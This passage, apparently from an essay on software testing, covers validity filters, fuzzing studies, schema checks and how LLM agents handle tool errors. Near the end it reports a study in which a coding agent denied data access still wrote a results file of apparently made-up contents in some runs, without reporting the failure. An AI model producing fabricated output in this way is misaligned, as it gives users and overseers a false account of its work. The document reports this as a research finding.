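Automated validators can also delete failures that people would regard as genuine. Riccio and Tonella's results for handwritten digits include an extreme case. DeepXplore often produced digits on a background that was no longer fully black. The human assessors agreed on 93 of its 100 images, judging 75 valid and 18 invalid. About 69 of the valid images still showed the original digit, and the classifier had misread all of these. The validator DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 valid images and accepted all 18 invalid ones. A developer who used DAIV as a filter would therefore have deleted at least 59 of the roughly 69 genuine errors.

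SelfOracle did little better, rejecting 60 of these 75 images, although it agreed almost perfectly with people on the other generators' handwritten digits. On the ImageNet photographs, both validators made the opposite error and accepted everything, including four images from Sinvad that people agreed showed no real object.

Riccio and Tonella explain that the validators measure how closely an image resembles the training data, whereas people judge whether they can recognize what it shows. All the training digits had black backgrounds, so the validator classes a digit on grey as abnormal even if any person could read it. Such an input is off-nominal but has an obvious correct answer, so the argument from principle is no reason to delete it.

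Riccio and Tonella think corruption like DeepXplore's would rarely occur outside a test unless the camera malfunctioned. If so, q would be small, though it would be larger for an application that regularly receives poor scans.

Validators also disagree with each other. For one digit classifier, Dola's autoencoder rejected fewer than 1% of the images from DLFuzz, while a validator based on another kind of network rejected all of them. In Riccio and Tonella's later study, whenever people agreed about a handwritten digit from DLFuzz, they accepted it. The 42% average in Dola's study therefore depends heavily on the choice of validator.

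How researchers set the cut-off may be partly to blame. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville criticize the habit of using an unrelated dataset as the example of abnormal data, and recommend testing for differences in meaning that matter in the application. A cut-off that separates digits from clothes may be useless for separating readable digits from smears.

Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Cats are not fish*, argue that testers should distinguish errors on inputs that resemble the training data from errors on inputs that don't. The first kind suggests a defect in the model, while the second may mean only that the training data lacked such cases. In experiments with 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs, using this distinction improved the results of retraining by up to 21.5%. This result concerns repairing models rather than scoring them, but it gives developers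 a reason to group unfamiliar inputs separately, because errors on them can reveal what the training data lacks.

### Scoring an input and running it

The argument from principle supports a rule that a response must count as neither a failure nor a success if nobody has decided what the system should do with the input. ToolBench's old scoring rule counted such responses as successes. Until the shop decides how its agent should handle the 150 deleted cases, it can report 43 failures out of 850 scored responses, with 150 unscored.

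The shop may still have reason to run the agent on those 150 responses. Running it takes computing time, someone has to inspect the results, and the same effort could go to valid inputs that may exercise more of the system. Those objections are decisive for AutoTest, because a skipped call could not have shown that the routine was incorrect. They are weaker for an agent, because a run on a malformed response might reveal a crash, an endless series of retries or an unauthorized refund. People can recognize these as faults even if nobody has specified the ideal reply.

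Dola's own proposal for deployed systems requires invalid test inputs. It puts a validator in front of the network, so that an unfamiliar image produces an error message instead of a guess. Testers would then test the network only on valid images, but they would have to test the validator on a much wider range. If the shop also uses its schema check in deployment, it can use the 150 deleted responses to test that check and what happens after a rejection. If it uses the check only to clean up its tests, malformed responses will reach the agent in deployment, and the agent will have to detect them itself.

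## The case for keeping them: fuzzing and robustness testing

Some testers create malformed inputs on purpose. In fuzzing, they run a program on large numbers of random or partly random inputs and watch for crashes. The argument for doing this is that the bugs that survive until release tend to involve bad input. Specifications mostly describe what a program should do with good input, and programmers write their code and tests to match, giving less thought to everything else. If this is right, a validity filter deletes some of the most informative tests.

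### Noise on a phone line

*Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter, traces fuzzing to a stormy night in the autumn of 1988, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working from home over a dial-up connection. The storm put stray characters into his commands, which was normal for a bad line, but the characters also crashed programs, including some of the most basic ones on the system.

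To find out how common this was, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, wrote a program called fuzz that produces random characters. They fed streams of up to 100,000 characters to 88 standard utilities, such as text editors, compilers and command shells, on several versions of Unix. A utility failed if it crashed or hung. They did not check whether its output was correct, so they needed no specification, only the implicit oracle described above. On each of the six systems they tested fully, between 24% and 33% of the utilities failed.

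Most of the causes were ordinary programming mistakes. The debugger adb read characters in a loop that ended only at the end of a line, so it hung if the input stopped mid-line. A JSON record that breaks off halfway could hang a carelessly written parser in the same way.

In other cases the program detected the problem and then mishandled it. When a user asked one command shell to repeat a command that did not exist, the shell prepared an error message that quoted the request. But the code that printed the message treated a percent sign in the request as a formatting instruction, and the shell crashed. The units program, which converts measurements, caught each arithmetic error, counted it, and returned to the instruction that had caused it, so it looped forever. *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), a later chapter of the same textbook, explains that error-handling code is often less reliable than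 normal code because it rarely runs.

Miller and various co-workers repeated the tests over three decades:

| Study | Systems | Utilities that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Six versions of Unix | 24% to 33% |
| 1995 | Seven commercial versions of Unix | 15% to 43% |
| 1995 | GNU utilities | 6% |
| 1995 | Linux | 9% |
| 2006 | macOS | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux | 12% |
| 2020 | macOS | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 19% |

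In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) reported that their original technique produced higher failure rates on Linux and macOS than in their earlier studies. They had hoped it would find few failures, since fuzzing was widespread by 2020. The Linux increase, from 5 failures in 55 utilities to 9 in 74, is weak evidence that reliability declined, because the researchers tested a different set of utilities each time. The longest test files had also grown to about 100 million characters, a thousand times the maximum in the first study. But many of the old mistakes remained. Rust prevents many memory errors, yet 3 of the 14 utilities that volunteers had rewritten in it hung.

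These percentages count programs, and a program counts as failed if a single random file breaks it, however many others it handles. They therefore don't estimate r_i, the failure rate on the inputs that a filter would delete. The researchers also didn't run the utilities on valid files for comparison, so nobody can calculate a hidden share from their results. The first study does show that conventional testing had missed these bugs. In IBM's version of Unix, 24% of the utilities failed, even though it was a released commercial product that had been through the company's own tests.

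Security strengthens the case for keeping malformed inputs. The formula for the hidden share assumes that each input turns up in use with a fixed probability, but an attacker who discovers a fatal input can send it as often as they like. In 1988 a worm spread across the internet partly by exploiting a function that reads a line of text without checking its length. Miller and colleagues crashed two networking utilities, ftp and telnet, through the same function.

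### Exceptional arguments

In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a more systematic test than feeding programs purely random characters. Called Ballista, it tests the calls that programs make to an operating system. To save data, for example, a program calls a function and gives it three arguments: a file, the location of the data in memory, and the number of bytes to write. Ballista has a list of test values for each type of argument. The file might be open, closed or deleted; the location might be valid or empty; and the number might be 16, 0, −1 or the largest number the computer can represent. Ballista then calls the function with many combinations of these values. Because each list is for a type of argument rather than a particular function, testers can write it once and use it on hundreds of functions.

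*The Exception Handling Effectiveness of POSIX Operating Systems* (Koopman and DeVale, 2000) reports results for up to 233 functions on each of 15 operating systems. POSIX, a standard for operating system calls, defines error codes for many kinds of bad argument, so a function should often respond to a bad call by returning one. Depending on the system, between 18% and 33% of the tests ended in an abort, meaning that the calling program terminated abnormally. In roughly 6% to 19% of tests, the system gave no sign that anything was wrong. Five of the systems crashed completely after a single bad call.

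Ballista's rates are per test, so they are closer to r_i than Miller's. But the testers chose the values, and real programs probably pass the largest possible number much less often than Ballista does.

Developers disagreed about whether an abort was a fault. Some thought that a program with a bad memory location should stop at once so that the programmer would find the bug. That argument doesn't apply to silent failures, because the program carries on as if it had saved the data. Silent failures are also harder to detect, because the call appears to have succeeded. The Ballista researchers estimated the number of silent failures by comparing systems. If one system returned an error for a call and another reported success, they treated the reported success as suspect.

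Differential testing, which runs the same input on several programs and compares the results, lets testers use invalid inputs without first deciding what the correct response is. Lima, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing Bugs in JavaScript Engines through Test Transplantation and Differential Testing*, applied it to JavaScript engines, the programs that run JavaScript code in web browsers. They made random changes to existing test files and ran each altered file on several engines. They ignored files that every engine accepted or every engine rejected, and a person investigated those on which the engines disagreed. They reported 24 bugs found this way, and developers confirmed 17 of them.

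Differential testing has its own filters. Lima and colleagues started only from files that every engine could run, so they could be sure their own changes had caused any disagreement. The method also misses any mistake that all the engines share. The shop described earlier could still use a version of it on its 150 discarded responses by running two or three different agents on each. If one agent retries the lookup and another issues a refund, someone should read the transcripts. This would raise many more false alarms than testing JavaScript engines does, because two agents can respond differently and both be right.

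### Errors that software has already noticed

A program can also handle a clearly reported error badly. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, which spread data or computation across many machines. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that they affected most or all users. In 92% of these, the software detected a non-fatal error but handled it incorrectly. About a third of the catastrophic failures involved trivial mistakes, such as error handlers that were empty, only wrote to a log, or contained only a programmer's note to finish them later.

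*Fuzz Revisited* (1995), Miller's second study, had found something similar in single programs. When a program requests memory and none is left, the operating system returns a value that signals the failure. The researchers simulated this shortage and crashed almost half of the programs they tested.

The 92% figure is not the share of failures that a validity filter would hide, because the errors included failed machines and lost connections as well as bad data, and many of them would never have appeared among the generated inputs. The figure also reflects a selection effect. Developers of mature systems run the normal operations constantly and fix the bugs they find, so a large share of the remaining bugs will be in code that rarely runs. Agents still often fail on clean inputs, so faults probably cause a smaller share of their failures. That share should grow as agents improve on clean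 inputs, unless they improve equally on faulty ones.

### Inputs that never get past the parser

The strongest objection to keeping every malformed input comes from researchers who develop fuzzers. Most programs start by parsing their input, checking its structure and breaking it into parts. If the structure is wrong, the parser rejects the input and the rest of the program never runs. Gopinath, Bendrissou and colleagues calculate in *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (2020) that four random bytes have a one in four billion chance of forming the JSON fragment `[{}]`. A fuzzer that produces random bytes will therefore keep testing the same few rejection steps.

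In 1995, Miller's group sent random data to programs with graphical windows, and most of it got no further than the code that handles incoming messages. They then made the messages increasingly realistic, until each mouse click fell inside a window and each key press had a matching release. As they added more valid structure, the tests reached deeper into the programs and they found more bugs.

*Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) uses a simpler example, a date field, to compare kinds of fuzzer. Random characters will almost never form a date. Two random digits, three random letters and four more digits will usually fail too, because few three-letter combinations are month abbreviations. Even a generator that produces only real months and recent years may never test the leap-year rule for century years.

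One remedy is to start from valid files and alter them. AFL, a popular fuzzer, changes bytes at random and keeps any altered file that reaches code no earlier file had reached, then uses it as a starting point for further changes. This works well for images and other binary formats but less well for programming languages. In *Growing A Test Corpus with Bonsai Fuzzing*, Vikram, Padhye and Sen (2021) tried AFL on a compiler for ChocoPy, a small teaching language. Fewer than 0.01% of the inputs it generated were valid programs. AFL found some old bugs in the parser but could not thoroughly test the type checker, which looks for mistakes such as adding a number to a word.

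Grammar-based fuzzers avoid the problem by building inputs from a grammar, the set of rules that defines a format's syntax. But a program can have correct syntax and still use a variable that doesn't exist. Vikram and colleagues found that fewer than 9% of even very small random ChocoPy programs were free of such errors. Zest, an earlier tool, combines a generator with feedback from the program under test. It alters the random choices from which the generator builds an input, rather than the input's text, so the syntax stays correct. It then keeps the choices that cause the program to run new code. Its tests ran about 95% of the lines in the ChocoPy type checker.

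The objection is weaker for a language model, which has no parser to reject malformed text. If the shop's database returns half a record and the surrounding software passes it on, the model uses it to choose the next step, and the malformed response can affect every later step of the task. A compiler, by contrast, rejects a malformed program during parsing. But if the surrounding software parses each response first, the agent is more like a compiler, and testers would learn little from sending it a thousand broken records that all produce the same error message.

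### Coverage that counts only valid inputs

*Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing* (Gopinath, Mathis and colleagues, 2018) presents Pygmalion, a prototype that generates valid inputs without needing a grammar or example files. It gives a parser a very short input and records which characters the parser checked for when it rejected the input. It then supplies one of those characters and tries again. Once it has 100 valid inputs, it works out a grammar by tracking how the program processes each piece of them, then uses that grammar to generate more.

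The researchers compared Pygmalion with AFL on three small parsers, giving both the same amount of time. For AFL, they counted only the inputs that found a new path through the program.

| Format | Valid inputs, Pygmalion | Valid inputs, AFL | Coverage, Pygmalion | Coverage, AFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 782 of 1,000 | 0 of 36 | 55% | 0% |
| Arithmetic | 736 of 1,000 | 14 of 80 | 63% | 50% |
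| JSON | 778 of 1,000 | 19 of 39 | 43% | 23% |

Coverage here is the share of the program's statements that ran, but the researchers reported it only for code that handles valid inputs, reasoning that this code contains the program's real functions. In the first row, AFL had saved 36 web addresses, each because it took a path that no earlier input had taken, yet AFL's coverage is 0% because none of the addresses was valid. The code that detects a bad address, writes an error message and returns control to the user did run, but the score excluded it. If that code had contained an endless loop like the one in adb, the coverage score would have been the same.

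Invalid inputs from Pygmalion received no credit either. It produced 704 across the three formats because its learned grammars were slightly too permissive. Nearly valid inputs like these might expose a parser that accepts too much.

Gopinath and colleagues report that Pygmalion reached the highest coverage valid inputs can achieve on these programs, apart from one feature of web addresses. Valid inputs therefore cannot run 37% to 57% of each program's statements. Some of those statements probably have nothing to do with errors, such as functions for writing JSON instead of reading it. The rest handle bad input, and a tester who judged a fuzzer by its coverage with valid inputs would have no reason to exercise them.

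Gopinath and colleagues were open about the choice and recommended AFL to anyone who wanted invalid inputs. Their measure suits their aim of comparing how well different tools generate valid inputs. Such a measure becomes dangerous when developers use it to decide whether they have tested a program enough. It then works like a validity filter, because the invalid inputs run but their results don't count.

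### Learning a format in order to break it

Some researchers have tried to get the benefits of both kinds of input. Godefroid, Peleg and Singh (2017), in *Learn&Fuzz*, trained a neural network to write pieces of PDF files and tested the results on the PDF reader in Microsoft's Edge browser. They saw that their two goals conflict, because a network that has learned the format perfectly will never trigger the code that handles errors, while a poor one produces files that the reader rejects immediately.

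The network learned from about 63,000 text objects, the units that make up PDF files, and wrote new ones a character at a time. The researchers inserted each new object into an existing PDF and measured the pass rate, the share of files that the PDF reader processed without reporting a parsing error. When the network picked at random only after a space and otherwise chose the most likely character, the pass rate reached 97%. When it picked every character at random from its learned probabilities, more files failed, but files from the best version of this method ran more of the reader's code.

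Godefroid and colleagues then designed SampleFuzz, which puts errors where the parser is least likely to expect them. Suppose the network has written `/Typ` and gives `e` a very high probability of coming next. In about one in ten such cases, SampleFuzz writes the least likely character instead. The researchers compared it with four alternatives, running 30,000 files for each. Three of the alternatives replaced random bytes in real or network-written objects.

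| How the objects were made | Pass rate | Distinct instructions run |
|---|---|---|
| Network picks at random only after spaces, then random bytes | 37% | 563,930 |
| Real objects, then random bytes | 44% | 564,195 |
| Network picks every character at random, no added errors | 79% | 565,590 |
| Network picks every character at random, then random bytes | 42% | 566,964 |
| SampleFuzz | 68% | 567,634 |

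The researchers concluded that a pass rate of around 65% to 70% works best because it leaves enough valid files to reach deep into the program and enough invalid ones to test its error handling. The evidence for that range is thin. The gap between the best and worst methods is under 1% of the total instructions executed, although most of those are executed whatever object is inserted. If we subtract the instructions that the three original PDFs trigger on their own, SampleFuzz's lead over the worst method is about 5%. Its lead over the runner-up is only 670 instructions, and each of the two reached well over a thousand that the other missed. The best mix for another format could be quite different.

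None of these runs found a bug, which is unsurprising because Microsoft had already fuzzed the reader for months and fixed what it found. The researchers then ran the runner-up method, which had a pass rate of 42%, for nearly five days on 300,000 files. One file sent the reader into uncontrolled recursion until it ran out of memory for nested calls. Microsoft confirmed the bug and fixed it. No other method ran for that long, so this doesn't prove that a lower pass rate finds more bugs. But a team that kept only generators with high pass rates would have rejected the one that found this bug.

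### Nearly valid inputs

Changing the grammar itself is a more controlled way to produce errors. In *Grammar Mutation for Testing Input Parsers*, Bendrissou, Cadar and Donaldson (2023) make small changes to a format's rules and generate inputs from the altered version. JSON, for example, requires a comma between the items in a list but forbids one after the last item. If a tester changes that rule to allow a final comma, the generator will produce records whose only errors are extra commas at the ends of lists. A parser can't reject these records at the first character, so they test whether it enforces the rule.

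Invalid inputs are useful because the written rules and the program often disagree. Gopinath and colleagues note that few parsers implement even JSON correctly, and that bugs occur where the code departs from the specification. A validity filter based on the written rules deletes the inputs that the rules forbid, including any that the program wrongly accepts.

Compiler bugs give a rough idea of what testers would miss if they filtered out invalid inputs. *Well-Typed Programs Can Go Wrong* (Chaliasos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) examined a random sample of 320 type-checking bugs in the Java, Scala, Kotlin and Groovy compilers. Programs that the compiler should have rejected triggered about a third of the bugs. In more than half of the 320, the compiler rejected a correct program.

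That third is the closest figure in research on conventional software to the share of failures that a validity filter hides. A test suite of only valid programs would have missed those bugs and could have caught the rest. The figure counts only bugs that somebody noticed and reported, not failures in use. People are more likely to report a compiler for rejecting a correct program than for accepting a faulty one, so the true share may be higher. Even so, a third is far below the near-100% that "exactly" would require.

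Compiler testers can score invalid programs because the language defines what a compiler should do with them. In the ChocoPy course, the teaching software checks a student's compiler against a reference version by comparing their analyses of valid programs and their error messages and line numbers for invalid ones. Vikram and colleagues wanted most of their tests to be valid because valid programs illustrate the language better, but they held that a complete set must also include invalid ones.

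### What software developers do now

Fuzzing is now routine in large software projects. Meta, Google and Oracle use it on their products, as do the developers of web browsers and the Linux kernel, according to *SoK* (2024), a critical review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers. In their guidelines for the US government's standards institute, Black and colleagues include fuzzing among eleven minimum techniques for checking software. They also call for negative tests, which use invalid inputs and check for things the software should not do. For fuzzing, they suggest combining altered files with inputs generated from a grammar, since each can find bugs that the other misses. They say machine-learning code also needs specialized testing, which they do not cover.

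*High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (Crump, Turcotte and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines a grammar with extra conditions, such as requiring every row of a table to have the same number of columns. The tool produces 877 varied and valid programs per minute for testing a C compiler. Developers who can generate valid inputs this quickly have less need to delete invalid ones afterwards, but their tests will contain no invalid inputs unless someone adds them.

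### Fuzzing the tools that agents use

Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to agents in *ToolFuzz*. They first ran AFL on an agent's tool for several hours, but it found no inputs that resembled what an agent would send. They then built a fuzzer that works through users' requests. It targets both the tools and their documentation, because an agent that reads an incomplete description will often call a tool wrongly.

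One example in the ToolFuzz paper is a map search tool that fails on searches of 100 characters or more, a limit its description doesn't mention. ToolFuzz first calls the tool directly with many generated arguments until it finds some that cause an error, such as a very long string of addresses. It then gives those arguments and the tool's description to the agent's language model and prompts it to make the call. If the model refuses, ToolFuzz drops the arguments. Otherwise, a model writes a natural request that contains them, for example to locate places at those addresses. Finally, ToolFuzz sends the request to the agent and records a failure if the tool produces an error.

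The refusal step is a validity filter inside a fuzzer. Milev and colleagues included it because the generator has no information about a tool's purpose and might, for example, send a map tool a query for scientific papers. The filter is reasonable for the agent they tested, since arguments that agent would never send can't cause failures in use. But a different model might send them, so the discarded inputs could be worth keeping to test other agents.

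The filter seems to have saved a great deal of effort. The researchers compared ToolFuzz with two simpler methods, in which GPT-4o wrote requests after reading the tool's description, either alone or with its source code:

| Method | Requests tried | Requests that caused an error | Distinct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the description | 28,824 | 11,326 (39%) | 38 |
| GPT-4o with description and code | 20,440 | 6,939 (34%) | 42 |
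| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 (30%) | 41 |

ToolFuzz found about as many distinct errors as the simpler methods with far fewer requests, even though a smaller share of its requests caused an error. The simpler methods must have triggered the same errors repeatedly, so a high failure rate on generated inputs can come from just a few faults.

ToolFuzz also looks for wrong answers, which are harder to recognize than tool errors because of the oracle problem. It asks the same question in several ways, such as "Find grocery store near San Jose" and "Find supermarket near SJ USA", and checks whether the tool calls and results match. It flags a set of questions only if both differ and another model finds the agent's answer implausible. In one case, a request for cancer papers from 2020 returned one from 2024 because the search tool's description did not explain how to specify a date. Of 1,156 requests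 that ToolFuzz flagged, people confirmed 622 as real errors and judged the other 46% to be false alarms. For the simpler methods, more than 90% of flagged requests were false alarms.

The failing requests can help developers repair a tool's description. On a set of file-management tasks, agents succeeded 22% of the time with the original descriptions and 33% after a model rewrote them using the failing requests as examples. Rewriting the descriptions without those examples raised the rate to between 30% and 32%, so most of the gain came from better writing.

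ToolFuzz doesn't score what the agent does after a tool fails. In the map example, the agent passed the raw error message to the user, but the request would have counted as a failure even if the agent had shortened the search and found the place. ToolFuzz also doesn't alter what a tool returns, so it would not show how the shop's agent handles an order record with no status.

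## The case for checking inputs at run time instead

A developer can also stop malformed records before they reach the agent. Suppose the shop runs its schema check in the deployed system, between the order database and the agent, and blocks every response that the test filter would have deleted. The agent then never receives a record with no status, in testing or in use, so testing it only on valid records seems to match its working conditions. On this view, developers may discard invalid test inputs as long as they also discard invalid real ones.

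### Comfort zones

Rinard (2007) observes in *Living In The Comfort Zone* that software usually works on inputs like those its developers tested and tends to break on unusual ones. To define a program's comfort zone, Rinard runs the program on a set of training inputs and records which blocks of code execute. The zone is every input that the program can process using only those blocks. Most developers try to enlarge the zone by fixing bugs. Rinard instead proposes a rectifier, a small program that rewrites each input to fit the zone, discarding information if necessary.

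Rinard tried this on Pine, an email program, using 450 old messages as training inputs. The rectifier took fewer than 250 lines of code and reduced every message to plain text with four header fields. The test messages were 40 ordinary ones, 40 that had made Pine run unfamiliar code, and one that crashed Pine by exploiting a known bug. None of the 81 was originally in the comfort zone. The rectifier brought 78 of them into it, including the one that had crashed Pine. It also removed most attachments, along with details such as senders' names, although users could still consult the original message.

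Rinard expected narrow comfort zones to reduce the testing a program needs. The rectifier itself must still handle every conceivable input, but Rinard thought this feasible because a rectifier has one narrow job and needn't preserve everything. The hard testing therefore moves to a much smaller program. *Automatic input rectification* (Long, Ganesh and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that automates part of the work by learning from typical inputs what an application handles well. On five applications, including the VLC media player, it turned malicious files into harmless ones. The researchers also tried it on harmless but unusual files and paid people to compare the results. Much of the desirable content often survived, and in many cases all of it did.

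Neither method transfers neatly to agents. A language model runs essentially the same code on every input, so a record of executed blocks can't identify its comfort zone. Repair is also riskier for agents. When Rinard's rectifier finds no valid sender in a message, it inserts a default one, which does little harm in an email. If the shop's rectifier filled in a missing order status with "delivered", it would hide a fault that had been visible.

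### Recognizing an input before using it

Researchers in language-theoretic security, or LangSec, would reject the broken order record instead of repairing it. LangSec's home page, *The Tower of Babel*, recommends treating a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules. The code that receives an input then has to decide whether it belongs to that language. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, adds that the program should finish this check before it acts on any part of the input. If the checks are scattered through the code, the program may act on the first half of an input before it finds an error in the second.

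Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 security flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that the input handling they recommend would have prevented 35 of them. These are advocates' judgements based on bug reports, but they suggest that strict checking could prevent many failures.

The same researchers warn about parser differentials, in which two components read the same input differently. In a well-known group of Android bugs, the component that verified an app's signature and the component that installed the app disagreed about the package's contents, so an attacker could install something unverified. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) formalized a way of building attacks from such disagreements. Accidental disagreements matter here too, because the shop's test filter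 and its deployed check both read the same kind of record. If a JSON record contains two status fields, some parsers keep the first and others the last, so the two checks could both accept the record but produce different orders from it.

A strict check also needs exact rules. JSON has them, but many tool responses contain ordinary prose, such as a courier's note or a web page. A recognizer can confirm that the note is text in the right field, but not that it makes sense.

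### What schema validation checks

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification includes a weather tool whose output schema requires three fields: temperature and humidity as numbers, and conditions as text. When the agent asks for the weather, the client (the software that passes messages between the model and its tools) sends the call to the server and parses the reply as JSON. It should then check for the flag that a server sets when a tool has failed. If there is no flag, it checks that all three fields are present and have the right types. A reply that passes goes into the conversation for the model to read.

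The order of these steps matters. An accurate report that the weather service is down contains no temperature, so a client that checks the schema before looking for the flag will reject the report and may replace the server's explanation with an error about missing fields.

The specification requires servers to follow any output schema they provide, but the client's check against that schema can miss wrong values. The specification's sample reply gives a temperature of 22.5 degrees Celsius. A server that switched to Fahrenheit and sent 72.5 would pass, because the unit appears only in the field's description. Developers can add limits on values, but a mild 50°F would pass any limit that allows for a 50°C desert afternoon.

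Developers often don't write the schema separately. The Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit, for example, derives it from a function's return type, according to the protocol's *Structured Output* guide. The guide's sample function returns 17 degrees for London and 34 for Cairo. If it swapped the two temperatures, both would still be whole numbers and would pass the schema check.

### Controls on the model's own output

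Constrained decoding ensures that a language model's tool calls fit a required format, such as valid JSON, but it has no effect on the tools' responses. The model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time by choosing among candidates, and constrained decoding removes every candidate that would break the format. Developers sometimes assume that this solves the format problem. To prevent this confusion, the Model Context Protocol specification notes that a tool's structured results are unrelated to schema-constrained generation by a model.

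Constrained decoding can even hide a mistake in the model's own call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes a model that made an error on a rare character while writing a file path in a tool call. When the program running the model applied no format constraint, the call visibly broke off. When another program applied one, the call was well-formed but the character was missing from the path.

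If the shop's generator uses constrained decoding to write its 1,000 tool responses, none will be malformed, so the filter will delete none for bad syntax. The test will have the same gap as before, but there will be no syntax discards to reveal it.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested whether schemas improve an agent's tool calls. They described the same tools to a model in prose, with a schema, or with a schema plus detailed error messages for invalid calls. The agent had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps to diagnose a software problem.

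| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the input rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that didn't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two kinds of bad call fell by a combined 2.2 per run, while unhelpful valid calls rose by 2.1. The schemas seem to have mostly turned one kind of bad call into another. The model had only half a billion parameters and solved nothing under any condition, so the study can't show whether schemas help a capable agent finish its work. Detailed error messages made no difference to these averages, but a stronger model might use them better.

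### From a broken record to the agent's next action

Suppose a customer asks the shop for a refund on order 4471. The agent looks up the order, and the connection drops partway through the reply:

`{"order_id": "4471", "status": "deliv`

The client tries to parse this and fails, because the last piece of text has no closing quotation mark. The schema check never runs. The client can't put the record into the conversation, but it has to put something there, since the model is waiting for the result of its call. A simple client passes on the parser's own message:

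`JSONDecodeError: Unterminated string starting at: line 1 column 32`

The validator has worked correctly, but the agent now has a different off-nominal input. The message doesn't show whether the fault lies in the database, the connection or the agent's request. The agent may sensibly repeat the lookup. It may also decide that the order number was wrong and ask the customer for another, report that the order doesn't exist, or approve the refund without knowing the status. A test that uses only valid records wouldn't show which of these the agent does.

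The shop could write a more useful message: "The order database sent an incomplete reply. The order number was accepted. Repeat the lookup once, then pass the customer to a member of staff." That would probably help, but someone still needs to test the message as an input.

Some validators also repeat the rejected data in their error messages. If a price arrives in words, a common schema checker produces a message like `'twenty pounds' is not of type 'number'`. The agent can read the price from that message, which may help it or lead it to rely on data that the check was supposed to block.

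The check also comes too late to prevent an action. If the broken reply had followed a request to issue the refund, the money might already have left the shop's account. Rejecting the reply wouldn't bring the money back, and repeating the call could pay the customer twice.

### How agents respond to error messages

Woo and colleagues showed that an agent's next action depends on where an error message appears as well as on its wording. They gave six open models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, 60 invented scenarios in which a tool failed. The correct action was to repeat the call if the failure was temporary, and to stop and tell the user if it was permanent, such as a refusal of permission.

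In the usual arrangement, the message stayed in the tool response. The researchers compared this with adding a sentence of guidance there, for instance that a retry should succeed. They also tried deleting the failed call and putting the error and the guidance in a note in the user's turn. The figures are the share of cases in which each model took the correct action:

| Model | Temporary: message left in place | Temporary: guidance added | Temporary: note in user's turn | Permanent: message left in place | Permanent: note in user's turn |
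|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the message was left in, five of the six models retried the call after at most 37% of temporary failures. Those five always stopped after a permanent failure, while the sixth, Llama, almost never did. Each model seems to have tended either to give up or to retry, whatever the error. Five of them would therefore have scored perfectly on a test with only permanent failures.

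The note in the user turn stopped the first habit but not the second. Llama kept calling the tool even when the researchers added "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases once they kept the failed call in the conversation and started a new user turn after it. A second study brought the total to 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after a permanent failure in 95% of cases when the message was left in place, 2% when the failed call was deleted, and 100% when the call was kept and a note was added in a new turn.

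Woo and colleagues built this last arrangement into a recovery layer, software that recognizes errors from flags and wording and adds the note automatically. On ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*, the layer raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. On Loud/Quiet, Kraishan's benchmark, it made no measurable difference (−1.1 and +0.5 points). Loud/Quiet scores the final result of a longer task, so correcting one step may not change the score.

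The layer's rules gave the correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, and none for 66.3%. When the researchers used a client that had access to each fault's type, the success rate was another 16.8 points higher for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger ones. Better information about a fault therefore seems to help at least as much as better placement of the message.

These rules could misclassify errors from a run-time validator. They treat the phrase "is a required property" as a sign that the agent's arguments were wrong, and the guidance tells the agent that its call "cannot succeed as written." But a validator can also produce that phrase when a response lacks a required field. If the database omits an order's status, the guidance could tell the agent to correct a valid request.

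The researchers also ran a coding agent on six small projects with two models. When a data service explicitly refused access, the agent without the layer still wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs, although it had no data and must have made up the contents. With the layer, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no such file. Twelve runs is a small sample, and the study included none of the leading closed models, which may recover better.

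### Checks on content

A run-time check can cover more than format. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built one that learns regularities from clean runs. It might learn that a response always repeats the order number in the request, that prices are positive, or that a status is one of a few known values. If a response breaks one of these rules, the monitor leaves the data in place and adds a warning that describes the problem and lists tools the agent could use to recover.

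On ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the monitor raised completion from 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) to 90 of 320 (28.1%) across four models. It also helped on a simulated retail service much like the shop's. When the researchers replaced an order's status with a value outside the known set, one model completed 20 of 50 tasks with the monitor and 6 without it. When they made an order's totals inconsistent, the same model completed 35 tasks with or without the monitor.

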